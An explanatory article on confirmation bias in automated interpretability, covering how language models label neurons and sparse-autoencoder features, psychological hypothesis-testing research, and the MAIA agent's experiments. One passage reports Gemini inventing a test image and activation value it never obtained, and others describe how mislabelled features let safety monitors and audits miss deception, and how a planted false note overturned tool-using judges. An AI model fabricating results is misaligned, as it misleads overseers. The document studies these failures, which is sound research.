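# Confirmation bias in automated explanations of neurons and features

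## How units get their labels and what confirmation bias means here

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe what the parts of another neural network do. A typical description is a short phrase, such as "mentions of the name 'Neil'", for one component out of thousands or millions. Researchers at first studied these components by hand, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the move to automation to the large number of neurons that needed interpreting. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is small by present standards, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

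Many of these descriptions are wrong or cover only part of what a component does. One suspected cause is confirmation bias, in which the describing model produces an early hypothesis and then gathers or interprets evidence in ways that favour it. It is hard to establish how often this happens because several different faults can produce the same wrong description.

### Neurons, features and activations

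A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each neuron in a layer computes one number, called its activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds at that point in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the simplest kind of case, a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If raising or lowering that activation by hand also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things, it is fair to conclude that the neuron corresponds to blue.

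Many neurons respond to two or more unrelated kinds of input. In image models, for example, researchers have found neurons that respond to both pictures of poetry and pictures of dice. Such units are called polysemantic. The survey's stricter definition also requires that interventions on both kinds of activation change the model's behaviour. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so some neurons have to represent several.

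A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to rewrite a larger model's internal state as a sum of a few features out of many. Researchers hoped that each feature would have one meaning, where neurons had several. A feature has an activation at each token, just as a neuron does. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, holds 24,576 of them for a single early layer of GPT-2 Small. One responds to a first name. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "mentions of the name 'Neil'", and GPT-4o mini produced almost the same words. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that automatic descriptions of features scored higher on average than those of neurons, but this does not guarantee that any particular feature has a single meaning. From here on, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature, and a unit's "label" is the description that a person or a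 program gives it.

### From top examples to a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out the best-known method while working at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who tried to improve on the method, describe the label-writing step closely enough to follow:

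1. Run 60,000 random excerpts from the model's training data, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Rank the excerpts by the highest activation that any single token in them produces, and keep the top five.
3. Write each of the five out as a column of tokens, with the activation next to each token. For the "blue" neuron a stretch of the column might run: "sky" 0, "was" 0, "blue" 9.
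4. Hand these columns to GPT-4, after a few worked examples, and ask for a short description of what the neuron does.

GPT-4's answer is the label. This is a "one-pass pipeline" because GPT-4 cannot get a sixth excerpt or test a sentence of its own. A separate stage then computes a simulation score, which is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those a model predicts from only the label. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8.

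Five excerpts of 64 tokens come to 320 tokens, out of the 3.84 million that were run through the model. The lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give different figures for the same step, with the top 20 of 50,000 excerpts used for the explanation. On either count, fewer than one excerpt in two thousand reaches the model that writes the label. Atkinson and Feucht report that the OpenAI team found strongly activating excerpts led to better explanations than random ones, since most neurons activate so rarely that a random excerpt is likely to have activations of almost all zeros. But the method can only pick up what a unit responds to *most*, and a polysemantic unit may respond almost as strongly to something else.

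Asking for a short answer adds to the problem. Neuronpedia still offers a slightly adapted version of the OpenAI method, called *oai_token-act-pair*. It also offers a simpler method of its own, *np_max-act*, which gives the describing model the top tokens with 24 tokens of text around each peak and, in the site's words, "forces concise explanations". A phrase of four or five words has little room for a second, unrelated meaning. OpenAI listed among the limits of its work that a neuron may behave in ways that no succinct description can capture. Labels can also cover too much, including inputs to which the neuron does not respond. In their contributions list, Bills and colleagues credit one of their group, Leo Gao, with first noticing that the explanations were "overly broad" in this way.

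### Agents that run their own experiments

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses its own tests before it writes a label. It forms a hypothesis about the unit, composes or selects inputs, runs them through the network, looks at the activations and then either revises the hypothesis or designs another test. MAIA, an agent for image models, is the standard example, and Atkinson and Feucht single out this loop as perhaps its most important difference from the OpenAI pipeline. OpenAI had itself named something of the kind as the eventual goal in 2023. (Usage in the field is loose. Barez and colleagues call the label-writing model in a one-pass pipeline an "Investigator Agent", although it investigates nothing beyond the texts in its prompt.)

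Suppose a unit responds to the word "blue" and, a little less strongly, to the names of weekdays. All five top excerpts contain "blue", so a one-pass pipeline will very likely return "the colour blue". An agent can start from the same excerpts and the same guess, then test "a navy coat", "he felt blue" and "the bus leaves on Tuesday". The last sentence produces a high activation, so the agent has to change the label. But the agent might instead write ten sentences about skies, oceans and denim, find that the unit activates wherever "blue" appears, and return "the colour blue" with ten experiments behind it. That label would be just as wrong as the pipeline's but would look much better supported.

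### What people use the labels for

A bad label does little harm if people use it only as a caption while browsing a database such as Neuronpedia. But researchers in 2026 also build on labels, which can carry an error into later work.

Barez and colleagues describe one such use in PISCES, a method for removing a concept from a model's weights. PISCES uses automatically written feature descriptions to find the features that belong to the unwanted concept. It then locates the weight vectors that strongly activate those features and rewrites the vectors with the features' contributions turned negative. In the paper's worked example, the concept is bomb making, and a four-feature SAE contains two features about explosives and weapons, one about mathematical notation and one about furniture. PISCES edits out the first two and leaves the others alone. If the "furniture" feature also responded to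 explosives, the procedure as described would miss it, and part of the concept would stay in the model.

Monitoring depends on labels in the same way. The survey outlines a system in which a second model inspects the labelled features that are active while the main model writes, and stops the output if, for example, features about explosives start to feed features about a particular chemical. Wrong labels matter even more in audits. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team would have missed any features that influence deception but have harmless-looking descriptions. A label that is too narrow does more harm here than an obviously garbled one because nobody has a reason to look at the unit again.

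Agents that call interpretability tools are the newest users of these labels. An agent may use a label as a premise in its reasoning without any person having read it. It is less clear how much depends on such descriptions in practice, since the survey also cites work in which activation oracles, a related tool for putting a model's internal states into words, gave auditing agents no clear advantage. It does seem clear that a single describing model repeats its systematic errors across the features it labels, whereas human investigators, as Barez and colleagues point out, are at least somewhat independent of one another.

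### Confirmation bias

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), the standard review of the psychological evidence, uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". The term refers mostly to selectivity that the person is unaware of, unlike a trial lawyer's deliberately one-sided case. Nickerson also separates a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they care about, from an unmotivated one, in which they treat evidence lopsidedly even though they have no stake in the answer, and experiments document both.

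The unmotivated form of confirmation bias is the one that applies to language models. An agent is biased in this sense if it tends to choose tests, interpret results or stop testing in ways that favour the hypothesis it already has, whether or not pride, stubbornness or a wish to be right is involved. Some psychologists have doubted that motive is needed even in people. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, whom Nickerson cites, argued that much of what is called confirmation bias comes from thinking about one hypothesis at a time and never asking how well a rival would predict the same observation.

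Nickerson's definition mentions two activities, seeking and interpreting. For a system that runs experiments it is useful to add the decision to stop.

When gathering evidence, people tend to look for what they would expect to find if their hypothesis were true. For a unit, this means choosing positive tests, which are inputs that should activate it according to its current label, such as the ten sentences about skies and denim. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes this bias from the kind that most earlier studies of language models had measured. Those studies gave a model a claim and a set of arguments, then checked whether it favoured the supporting ones. A system that explores on its own can go wrong earlier, when it chooses what to look at.

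Expectations can change how people interpret the same evidence. In an experiment by Darley and Gross (1983), which Nickerson reports, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Those who believed the child came from a well-off family rated her performance above grade level, while those who believed she came from a poor family rated it below.

A likelihood ratio describes the error in such readings more exactly. An observation *D* favours hypothesis *H* over a rival *R* to the extent that *p(D|H)/p(D|R)* exceeds 1. If *H* is "the colour blue" and *R* is "the colour blue or a weekday", a high activation on "the sky was blue" is about as probable under either, so the ratio is near 1 and the result favours neither. A describer that considers only *p(D|H)* will still count it as support for *H*. The activation on "Tuesday" does distinguish the two, because *H* predicts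 a low value and *R* a high one.

Some working notes from describing models on Neuronpedia show what a lopsided reading might look like. In one case, the model listed seven tokens that had followed a unit's strongest activations: a hyphen, "identifying", "dict", "frequency", "questions", "with" and "vital". It then called the pattern around "identifying" "very strong" and set aside the tokens that the unit promotes in the output as "just diverse". In another, the model noted texts on medical research, a zip archive, a shooting event and a person's name, then looked for the "common thread" between them. Two passages can't show how often this happens. They also don't show that an early guess caused the reading, since a request for one concise label would lead any describer to look for a common thread.

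**Stopping.** Nickerson cites Pyszczynski and Greenberg (1987) for the view that people generally need less evidence to accept a hypothesis than to reject it. An agent with the same asymmetry would stop after a few tests agreed with its guess but keep testing if they did not. Stopping is biased when the agent ends the search sooner after results that support its guess than it would after results that contradict it. Stopping early is not a bias in itself, because experiments take time and cost money, and every search has to end.

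Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in language models that use tools to judge the work of other agents. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, they gave each judge a false note, supposedly from an authority, that had no bearing on the right verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, even though the judges had collected decisive evidence. Some judges stopped checking at the first sign that agreed with the note. Others checked and reached the right conclusion, but deferred to the note anyway. Still others made up support for the change.

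That result concerns judges rather than units, and it does not separate two possible explanations. A model that adopts a hypothesis supplied by someone else may be protecting the hypothesis, or it may simply trust the person. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) acknowledges this ambiguity in its own experiments, which give the agent a hypothesis before it begins to search. When the hypothesis came from the user, its effects fit confirmation bias, trust in the user and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) equally well. Automated labelling offers a clearer case when the describing model makes the first guess unaided. The same ambiguity arises when an agent starts from an existing database label or from a researcher's hunch in its instructions.

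The room for bias also depends on the kind of system. A one-pass pipeline fixes in advance which excerpts the model receives and when the work ends, so the model only interprets the excerpts. An interpretability agent also chooses the excerpts and decides when to stop.

### Wrong labels with other causes

"The colour blue" is the wrong label for the made-up unit however the label came about, and two possible explanations for the error don't involve confirmation bias.

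The describing model may never have received the contrary evidence. If all five excerpts contain "blue" and none has a weekday that activates the unit, then "the colour blue" is a sensible label, and an impartial reader would write the same. The fault lies with the people who decided to sample only the excerpts that activate the unit most strongly. That sampling favours a narrow label, which could be called a bias of the pipeline as a whole, but it isn't confirmation bias, because no hypothesis about the unit existed when the excerpts were sampled.

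The model may also be too weak to find the pattern. Lee and colleagues provide good evidence that this happens. They kept the general method but replaced the columns of tokens and numbers with a simpler format, the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most strongly activating tokens. Five of them then rated the resulting labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced which. With GPT-3.5 as the describing model, the average rating rose from 3.49 to 4.31. With GPT-4 it rose only from 4.37 to 4.40, which was not statistically significant. The simpler format contained less information than the original, so a lack of evidence cannot explain GPT-3.5's lower ratings with the original format. The model seems to have had trouble with the layout, which is a limit on ability rather than attachment to an earlier idea.

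Telling these causes apart requires a comparison like the one in Bruner and Potter (1964), which Nickerson's review describes. Bruner and Potter showed people a badly out-of-focus picture and slowly brought it into focus, asking at each step what it was. Viewers who had guessed early kept their guess even when the picture was sharp enough for people who had not seen the blurred version to identify it correctly. The second group saw the same sharp picture and lacked only the earlier guess, so neither the quality of the picture nor the difficulty of the task can account for the error.

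The equivalent test for a unit is to give two copies of a describing model the same activations, including those for the weekday sentences, after only one copy has proposed a label. If both miss the weekdays, the model is too weak. If only the copy that proposed a label misses them, the earlier label probably caused the error. If a model that gave a wrong label in ordinary use corrects it as soon as the weekday sentences appear, it lacked only the evidence. The causes can also combine. Top examples lead an agent to a first guess that is too narrow, and the tests it runs next determine whether it keeps that guess.

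## Why an early label can survive evidence against it

An agent that tests the label "the colour blue" only on skies, oceans and denim can read every result correctly and still keep the wrong label, because the correct label would predict the same results on those inputs. Psychologists first studied this problem using a number puzzle.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether the set fitted. Students were to announce a rule only when highly confident of it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", which Wason chose because it is much broader than the rules that 2, 4, 6 suggests. A student who thinks the rule is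 "increasing by two" and tests only sets that increase by two, such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, will always be told that they fit.

Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of eight sets before announcing, compared with 3.7 for the 22. The six also more often tried sets that conflicted with their own stated reasons. Their average ratio of conflicting sets to agreeing sets was 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the others.

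Students tended to keep their first ideas. In 18 of the 22 wrong cases, the reason a student gave for the first set was at least part of the rule they announced. After Wason rejected a rule, the student's next set still fitted it more than half the time. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them proposed first that the middle number was the average of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, and then that each number came from adding a constant to the one before. Wason compared this to magical thinking, where people blame a failed spell on its pronunciation.

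Ten of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule got it right at the next attempt. But an experimenter told them they were wrong, and an agent that labels units usually has nobody to do that. *Failing to Falsify* gave a version of the task to eleven language models and found the same preference in their choice of tests. Every model proposed more sets that fitted its current guess than sets that conflicted with it.

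### What positive tests can expose

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected to the usual reading of Wason's result. The students had favoured positive tests, in this case sets that fitted their own guess. That is a way of choosing tests, and it does not by itself protect a hypothesis from refutation. 8, 10, 12 would have refuted "increasing by two" if the real rule had been "numbers below ten". What a positive test can expose depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, and Klayman and Ha worked through the five possible relations. Applied to labels, they look like this:

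| Relation | Label | What activates the unit | Tests on inputs the label covers | Tests on inputs outside the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | "blue" | blue, weekdays | always succeed | can expose the error |
| Too broad | "colours" | blue | can expose the error | never expose it |
| Partial overlap | "colours" | blue, weekdays | can expose the error | can expose the error |
| No overlap | "colours" | weekdays | always expose the error | can expose the error |
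| Exact match | "blue" | blue | always succeed | never activate the unit |

If a label is too narrow, every input that fits it activates the unit, so these positive tests cannot reveal the error, however many are run. Only an input outside the label can reveal the missing meaning. Wason's students were in this position because their guesses were narrower than the true rule. If a label is too broad, positive tests can expose the error. An agent that tests the label "colours" on "a red door" and "green paint" soon finds inputs that fail to activate the unit, whereas inputs without colours would never show that the label was wrong.

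A check that consists entirely of positive tests can miss a neuron's second meaning. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes such a check for neurons in image models. A text-to-image model generates pictures of the concept in the label, and the check measures what proportion of them activate the neuron strongly. A low proportion is good evidence against the label, and a high one rules out a label that is much too broad. But a neuron that also responds to an unrelated concept would score just as high as one that doesn't.

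### When positive testing is sensible

Klayman and Ha also argued that positive testing is often the better choice, because most properties that people investigate are rare. The argument needs only a little algebra. Let *h* be the share of all inputs that the label covers and *t* the share that activates the unit. Let *z₊* be the chance that a random input covered by the label fails to activate the unit, and *z₋* the chance that a random input outside the label activates it anyway. The activating inputs are the ones the label gets right plus the ones it misses:

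*t* = *h*(1 − *z₊*) + (1 − *h*)*z₋*

If the label is about the right size, so that *h* = *t*, this reduces to

*z₊* / *z₋* = (1 − *t*) / *t*

Suppose 1% of inputs have a property, and a label for it also covers 1% of inputs, but not exactly the same ones. The label makes as many false inclusions as omissions, but the false inclusions are among the 1% of inputs it covers, while the omissions are scattered among the other 99%. A positive test, which checks an input the label covers, is therefore 99 times as likely to expose an error as a test of a random input outside the label. Klayman and Ha's example of testing outside the label is looking for AIDS cases among people whom nobody believes to be at risk.

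This defence requires that units activate rarely, which they do, and that the label be about the right size, which is much more doubtful. A label based on the strongest activations will tend to be too narrow, and *z₊* is zero for a label whose only error is being too narrow. The defence therefore fails for the kind of error that top examples tend to produce.

Klayman and Ha distinguish two things that people mean by seeking disconfirmation: testing cases that should lack the property, and testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. An agent should do the second, which may or may not involve testing inputs outside its label. They describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980) in which the experimenters called each set of numbers either DAX or MED instead of answering "yes" or "no". DAX stood for Wason's rule and MED for everything else. Participants made even fewer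 negative tests than usual, yet they solved the puzzle much more often, because they treated MED as a second rule and ran positive tests on that too. For a unit labelled "blue", a positive test of the rival label "weekdays" is also a test outside "blue", and a much better one than a random sentence.

How well people test hypotheses may also depend on whether they have to come up with them. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently looked for disconfirming evidence when they only had to assess hypotheses, but used a different strategy when they also had to generate them. Interpretability agents normally do both. The experiments were on people, so they don't establish whether separating the two tasks would help a language model.

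The consequences of each kind of error also matter. Klayman and Ha point out that an employer may worry more about hiring someone incompetent than about overlooking a good candidate, while a doctor dealing with a serious infectious disease worries more about missing a case. Like the doctor, a safety team that audits labelled features for deception has more reason to worry about missing a case than about a false alarm.

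### A unit with two meanings

Take a made-up unit and a million tokens of text. The unit activates at 10 on 1,000 tokens with meaning A and at 5 on 3,000 tokens with meaning B, and stays at zero on everything else. The top 20 examples are all A. So are the top 1,000. A describing model that receives them will write the label "A", which fits every example it has and covers a quarter of the tokens that activate the unit. (The label would still earn some credit in a simulation score, since it predicts the highest activations correctly.)

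An agent now has three ways to look for the error:

- It can test more inputs with meaning A. The chance that any of these exposes the error is zero.
- It can test random tokens outside the label. Of those 999,000 tokens, 3,000 activate the unit, or one in 333. Twenty such tests would all miss B about 94% of the time.
- It can draw tokens at random from the 4,000 that are known to activate the unit, and check whether the label covers them. Three in four of those draws land on B.

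Klayman and Ha call the last of these a positive target test, and they show that it works better than random tests outside the hypothesis whenever the property is rare and the hypothesis is about the right size. Here it works better even though the label is much too narrow. The positive target test looks for the same 3,000 tokens among 4,000 instead of 999,000, so each draw is about 250 times as likely to find one.

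Top examples also come from the activating tokens, but selecting them by strength loses this advantage. Some pipelines partly restore it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice as favouring the highest activations while adding some examples from lower in the range. If a pipeline sorted this unit's activating tokens by strength and cut them into four equal bands, only the top band would contain A, so one example from any other band would reveal B.

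### Missing a meaning by chance

Random draws can still miss a meaning that is less common than B is here. Suppose B makes up 10% of the pool a pipeline samples from. Each draw misses B with probability 0.9, so five independent draws all miss it with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and 20 draws with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. It takes 29 draws to bring the chance of missing B below 5%.

A 12% risk for each unit adds up when a pipeline labels thousands of them. If all 24,576 features in the GPT-2 Small layer on Neuronpedia had a second meaning with a 10% share, 20 random draws per feature would miss about 3,000 of those meanings. A meaning's share also depends on the text the researchers used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which different datasets led to inconsistent descriptions, and a meaning with a 10% share in web pages might have almost none in novels.

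A larger sample may still contain only one example of B, which may not be enough to change the label. With 20 draws, there is a 27% chance that B appears exactly once. The describing model then has 19 examples that fit "A" and one that doesn't, which could be either noise or evidence against the label.

### How a label outlasts contrary activations

A label can stay in place in at least five ways even when some activations contradict it. There is evidence for some of these, though much of it comes from agents that do other kinds of science, and the rest are so far only logical possibilities.

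Because of how the usual pipelines are designed, the describing model may never receive the contrary cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, used the top five activating sentences as raw examples for their own descriptions, to stay in line with existing methods. In the two-meaning unit above, that choice guarantees that B stays hidden. How many real units resemble it is an empirical question. An agent that keeps choosing inputs that fit its own label will also miss the contrary cases.

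A describer may also see the contrary result but dismiss it as noise or a fault in the tool. This is sometimes right, but it is a mistake to do so without testing similar inputs. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to settings with random error, where even the best hypothesis makes some wrong predictions and a single failure is only partial evidence against it. Suppose that, even when the label is correct, one in 50 inputs from outside the label activates the unit for no discernible reason. One unexpected activation is then only weak evidence against the label. If the describer writes three more sentences of the same kind and all three activate the unit, coincidence is a poor explanation, because independent accidents would produce that result only about once in 125,000 attempts.

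There is good evidence that agents ignore results in this way, although it doesn't come from work on units. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of language-model agents working on problems from eight scientific domains. In 68% of the traces (the step-by-step records of the runs), the agent gathered a result but didn't use it. In only 26% of traces, the agent revised a belief because a result had refuted it. That 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the agent's hypothesis was right from the start and it had nothing to revise. The annotations also came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested. The 68% is harder to discount, and it fell only to 60% on the problems that most required hypothesis testing.

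An agent may ignore contrary evidence for reasons other than attachment to its hypothesis. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) argues that large audits of agents cannot identify why evidence was ignored without known answers to compare against. In its targeted tests, models could interpret the relevant evidence and find it in a full experimental record, but could not work out what their candidate hypotheses predicted about it. An agent with that weakness could see a high activation on "Tuesday" and not notice that the label "the colour blue" predicts a low one. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes behaviour closer to confirmation bias. Its agents had to discover how the variables in simple equations were related. They tended to commit early to a first hypothesis, then read new evidence as support for it or build on it without reconsidering the alternatives.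 Neither result shows an agent blaming its tools for an activation that contradicts its label, though this remains possible.

An agent could also protect a label by widening its wording. After a high activation on "Tuesday", it could change "the colour blue" to "descriptive words in everyday contexts", which the new result doesn't contradict. Further widening would leave a label that excludes so little that almost no high activation could count against it. Many of the inputs such a label covers would fail to activate the unit, and positive tests are good at finding those failures, but the agent would have to count them as well as the successes. OpenAI's researchers did notice overly broad labels, but in a one-pass pipeline, where there is no earlier label to defend. Wason's students offer a partial parallel in people, since they reworded a rejected rule without giving it up. None of this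 work documents labelling agents widening a label in response to contrary activations, so that remains a logical possibility.

Averaging can also hide activations that contradict a label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that should activate a feature according to its label and five neutral ones that should not. They took the highest activation in each sentence, and the label passed if the first group's mean exceeded the second's. For the two-meaning unit, the five sentences about A average 10. The label still passes if one neutral sentence happens to contain B, which raises the neutral average to 1, or even if all five do, which raises it to 5. A label that is far too broad can also pass, because one activation of 10 and four of zero average 2, which exceeds a neutral average of zero. The pass rule guarantees these results, however often such cases occur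 among real labels. This matters less when comparing methods across thousands of features, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, than when checking one label that somebody intends to rely on.

Finally, a label may never be checked again once it is in a database. Reuse is common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took many of their input-based descriptions from public repositories, after confirming on a random sample that these matched the ones their own version of the method produced. Such a match shows that the method is consistent, but two runs on top examples would agree on "A" just as readily as on a correct label. Any doubts the describer had may also be lost, because a stored label doesn't include them. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) found such doubts in agents tested on data altered so that the evidence pointed to a different answer. Runs that kept the original answer claimed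 full support for it only 13% of the time, compared with 84% for runs that followed the new evidence.

People may be slow to question a label that sounds right. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) report a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment agency who used an algorithm to assess each client's risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors' relative confidence in the final assessment rose when the explanation of the algorithm's output named causes they already considered important. This is only indirect evidence about how researchers treat a plausible label, because the explanations concerned jobseekers, not neurons.

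In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent re-examine attention heads that human researchers had already described. Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between tokens. A 2024 paper had called one of the re-examined heads a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 new texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. However, the original description came from a study of one narrow task and the new texts were general, so the head may well behave as described on that task and differently elsewhere.

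## What the MAIA agent's experiments showed

In one documented case, MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, settled on a label too soon. Its developers at MIT, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, warned in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) that it still needed human supervision to catch mistakes such as confirmation bias. They published its tools, its instructions and one example of the failure, but not how often it happened. GPT-4V, the model that ran the experiments, dates from 2023, so later models may behave differently.

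### How MAIA works

MAIA labels units in image models. It uses GPT-4V, which accepts images as well as text, to write short Python programs, then runs them and returns the results to GPT-4V. One function the programs can call runs a set of images through the network under study. For each image, it returns the unit's activation and a copy of the image with everything darkened except the region that activates the unit most.

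MAIA often begins by requesting the 15 images that activate the unit most strongly from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It can then make its own test images, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures from text prompts and Instruct-Pix2Pix to edit pictures according to written instructions. In one experiment MAIA compared a bowtie on a pet with a bowtie on a child, and in another it added antelope horns to a horse. It can also have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the results without access to the earlier experiments, which Rott Shaham and colleagues added as a precaution to limit confirmation bias.

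Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA written instructions to list several hypotheses, to consider that a unit might respond to unrelated concepts, and to keep experimenting until it had proved or disproved every hypothesis. These instructions discourage several of the habits that lead an agent to keep a wrong label, but three details of the set-up encourage such habits.

MAIA's instructions include the line "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." Suppose a unit activates at 10 on trains and at 5 on dogs, and MAIA tests trains first. On a literal reading of the rule, MAIA should keep the label "trains" unchanged after testing dogs, which makes it less likely to find a weaker second meaning. The rule is partly justified, because the task was to describe what activates a unit *most*, and a weak activation can simply mean that the generator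 produced a poor image.

A second problem is in the experiment log, which includes an instruction to continue experimenting when activations fall below a threshold set from the top examples. MAIA gets no such reminder after a high activation, so the software encourages a longer search after low activations than after high ones. MAIA also chooses which results to log, and its later programs cannot use the ones it leaves out, so a contrary result could be lost. Rott Shaham and colleagues varied MAIA's tools to see which ones mattered, but they did not vary these instructions, so the size of any effect is unknown.

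### The underwater image

Rott Shaham and colleagues describe a failure they call confirmation bias, which can occur when MAIA generates an image that activates a unit more strongly than any of the top examples. MAIA sometimes stops experimenting at that point and labels the unit as responding to whatever is in that image, without testing whether a more general label would fit. In the case they illustrate, MAIA did this after generating a single underwater picture.

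That is only one transcript, and the paper gives no rate more precise than "sometimes". The project's website, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), points readers to full experiment logs, so other researchers could try to count the cases, though they would first have to agree on when a search had ended too soon.

It is also debatable whether the underwater case is confirmation bias. The paper's introduction lists confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples as separate pitfalls, and the second describes this case at least as well as the first. A news article from the same laboratory, MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, similarly uses "confirmation bias" for cases where MAIA wrongly confirms its initial hypothesis, and lists premature conclusions from minimal evidence as another failure.

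MAIA does not seem to have held on to its first idea. It gave the newest and most striking result more weight than 15 real photographs, which is nearly the reverse of what Bruner and Potter's viewers did when they kept their early guess about a blurred picture. Confirmation bias could still have affected its decision to stop. If MAIA would have continued after a low activation, it stopped because the result was favourable, which is a biased way to stop. The transcript cannot show whether this happened, because it only records what MAIA did after a high activation. One could test this by rerunning MAIA many times from just before the underwater result, replacing the real activation with a low one in half of the runs, and comparing how many more experiments it performs in each half.

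The reminder in the log makes it likely that MAIA would have continued, in which case the software is partly responsible for the early stop. The narrow wording may also come from the instructions, which ask for a "very specific" label and give "dogs running on the grass" as better than "dog". The example therefore establishes that the experiments stopped too early, but confirmation bias is only a plausible, unproven interpretation.

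Rott Shaham and colleagues also tried two weaker models in place of GPT-4V, LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and found failures that look like confirmation bias from the outside. Both models tended to describe the resulting images instead of revising their hypotheses. Gemini once tested a picture of a dog standing on grass and then reported a cat lying on grass with an activation of 14.21, though neither the image nor the number existed. Such an agent could easily keep a wrong label, but only because it couldn't use the evidence.

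### When an edited image misleads

MAIA's tests depend on the quality of its images. Instruct-Pix2Pix sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one, or changed too much or too little of the image. It had particular trouble with unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion was sometimes unreliable with negative instructions, such as a prompt for a flagpole without a flag. According to Rott Shaham and colleagues, these errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong conclusion. They told MAIA to phrase edits positively ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt"), which reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

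Such editing failures make results that contradict a label ambiguous. Suppose MAIA's label is "bowties", and it edits a photograph of a dog in a bowtie to put the dog in a plain shirt instead. If the activation stays high, the unit may respond to something else, such as the dog, or the edit may have left the bowtie in place. Let *q* be the chance that the bowtie remains. The activation stays high with probability about *q* if the unit responds to bowties, and about 1 if it responds to dogs. The result therefore favours "dog" over "bowties" by a factor of about 1/*q*, which is 20 to 1 if the editor fails 5% of the time but only 2 to 1 if it fails half the time. In the second case, an agent would be right to hesitate before giving up its label.

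MAIA can usually resolve the doubt by looking at the edited picture. But this check can introduce bias if MAIA looks more carefully after results that contradict its label than after results that support it, because a failed edit can also support the label. For example, an edit meant to remove a bowtie might replace the dog as well. The activation would then fall, which would look like evidence for "bowties" even if the neuron was responding to the dog. No one has counted how often MAIA accepted a bad edit of either kind.

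### How well the labels predicted activations

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three image models, called ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP. They compared its labels with those of MILAN, an earlier model that describes a unit's top images without running experiments. Eight human interpretability researchers also labelled a quarter of the units, using MAIA's own tools and instructions. The comparison had three steps:

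1. GPT-4 took the three labels for a unit and, for each label, wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit strongly and seven for unrelated pictures. This gave a pool of 42 prompts.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 took one label at a time and chose from the whole pool the seven prompts that fitted the label best and the seven that fitted it worst.
3. An image generator, DALL-E 3, produced the pictures, and the researchers averaged the unit's activations on each group of seven.

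A good label should produce a wide gap between the predicted-positive pictures and the neutral ones. MAIA's labels did better than MILAN's in all three models. In CLIP, for instance, the positive pictures averaged 3.41 for MAIA, 2.79 for MILAN and 3.29 for the human experts, while the neutral pictures averaged between 1.74 and 1.89. These averages hide large differences between layers, as a selection from the results shows:

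| Layer | Units | MAIA: positive | MAIA: neutral | Experts: positive | Experts: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, res.1 (early) | 10 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| CLIP, res.4 (late) | 40 | 4.90 | 1.39 | 4.92 | 1.29 |
| DINO, MLP 3 (early) | 5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
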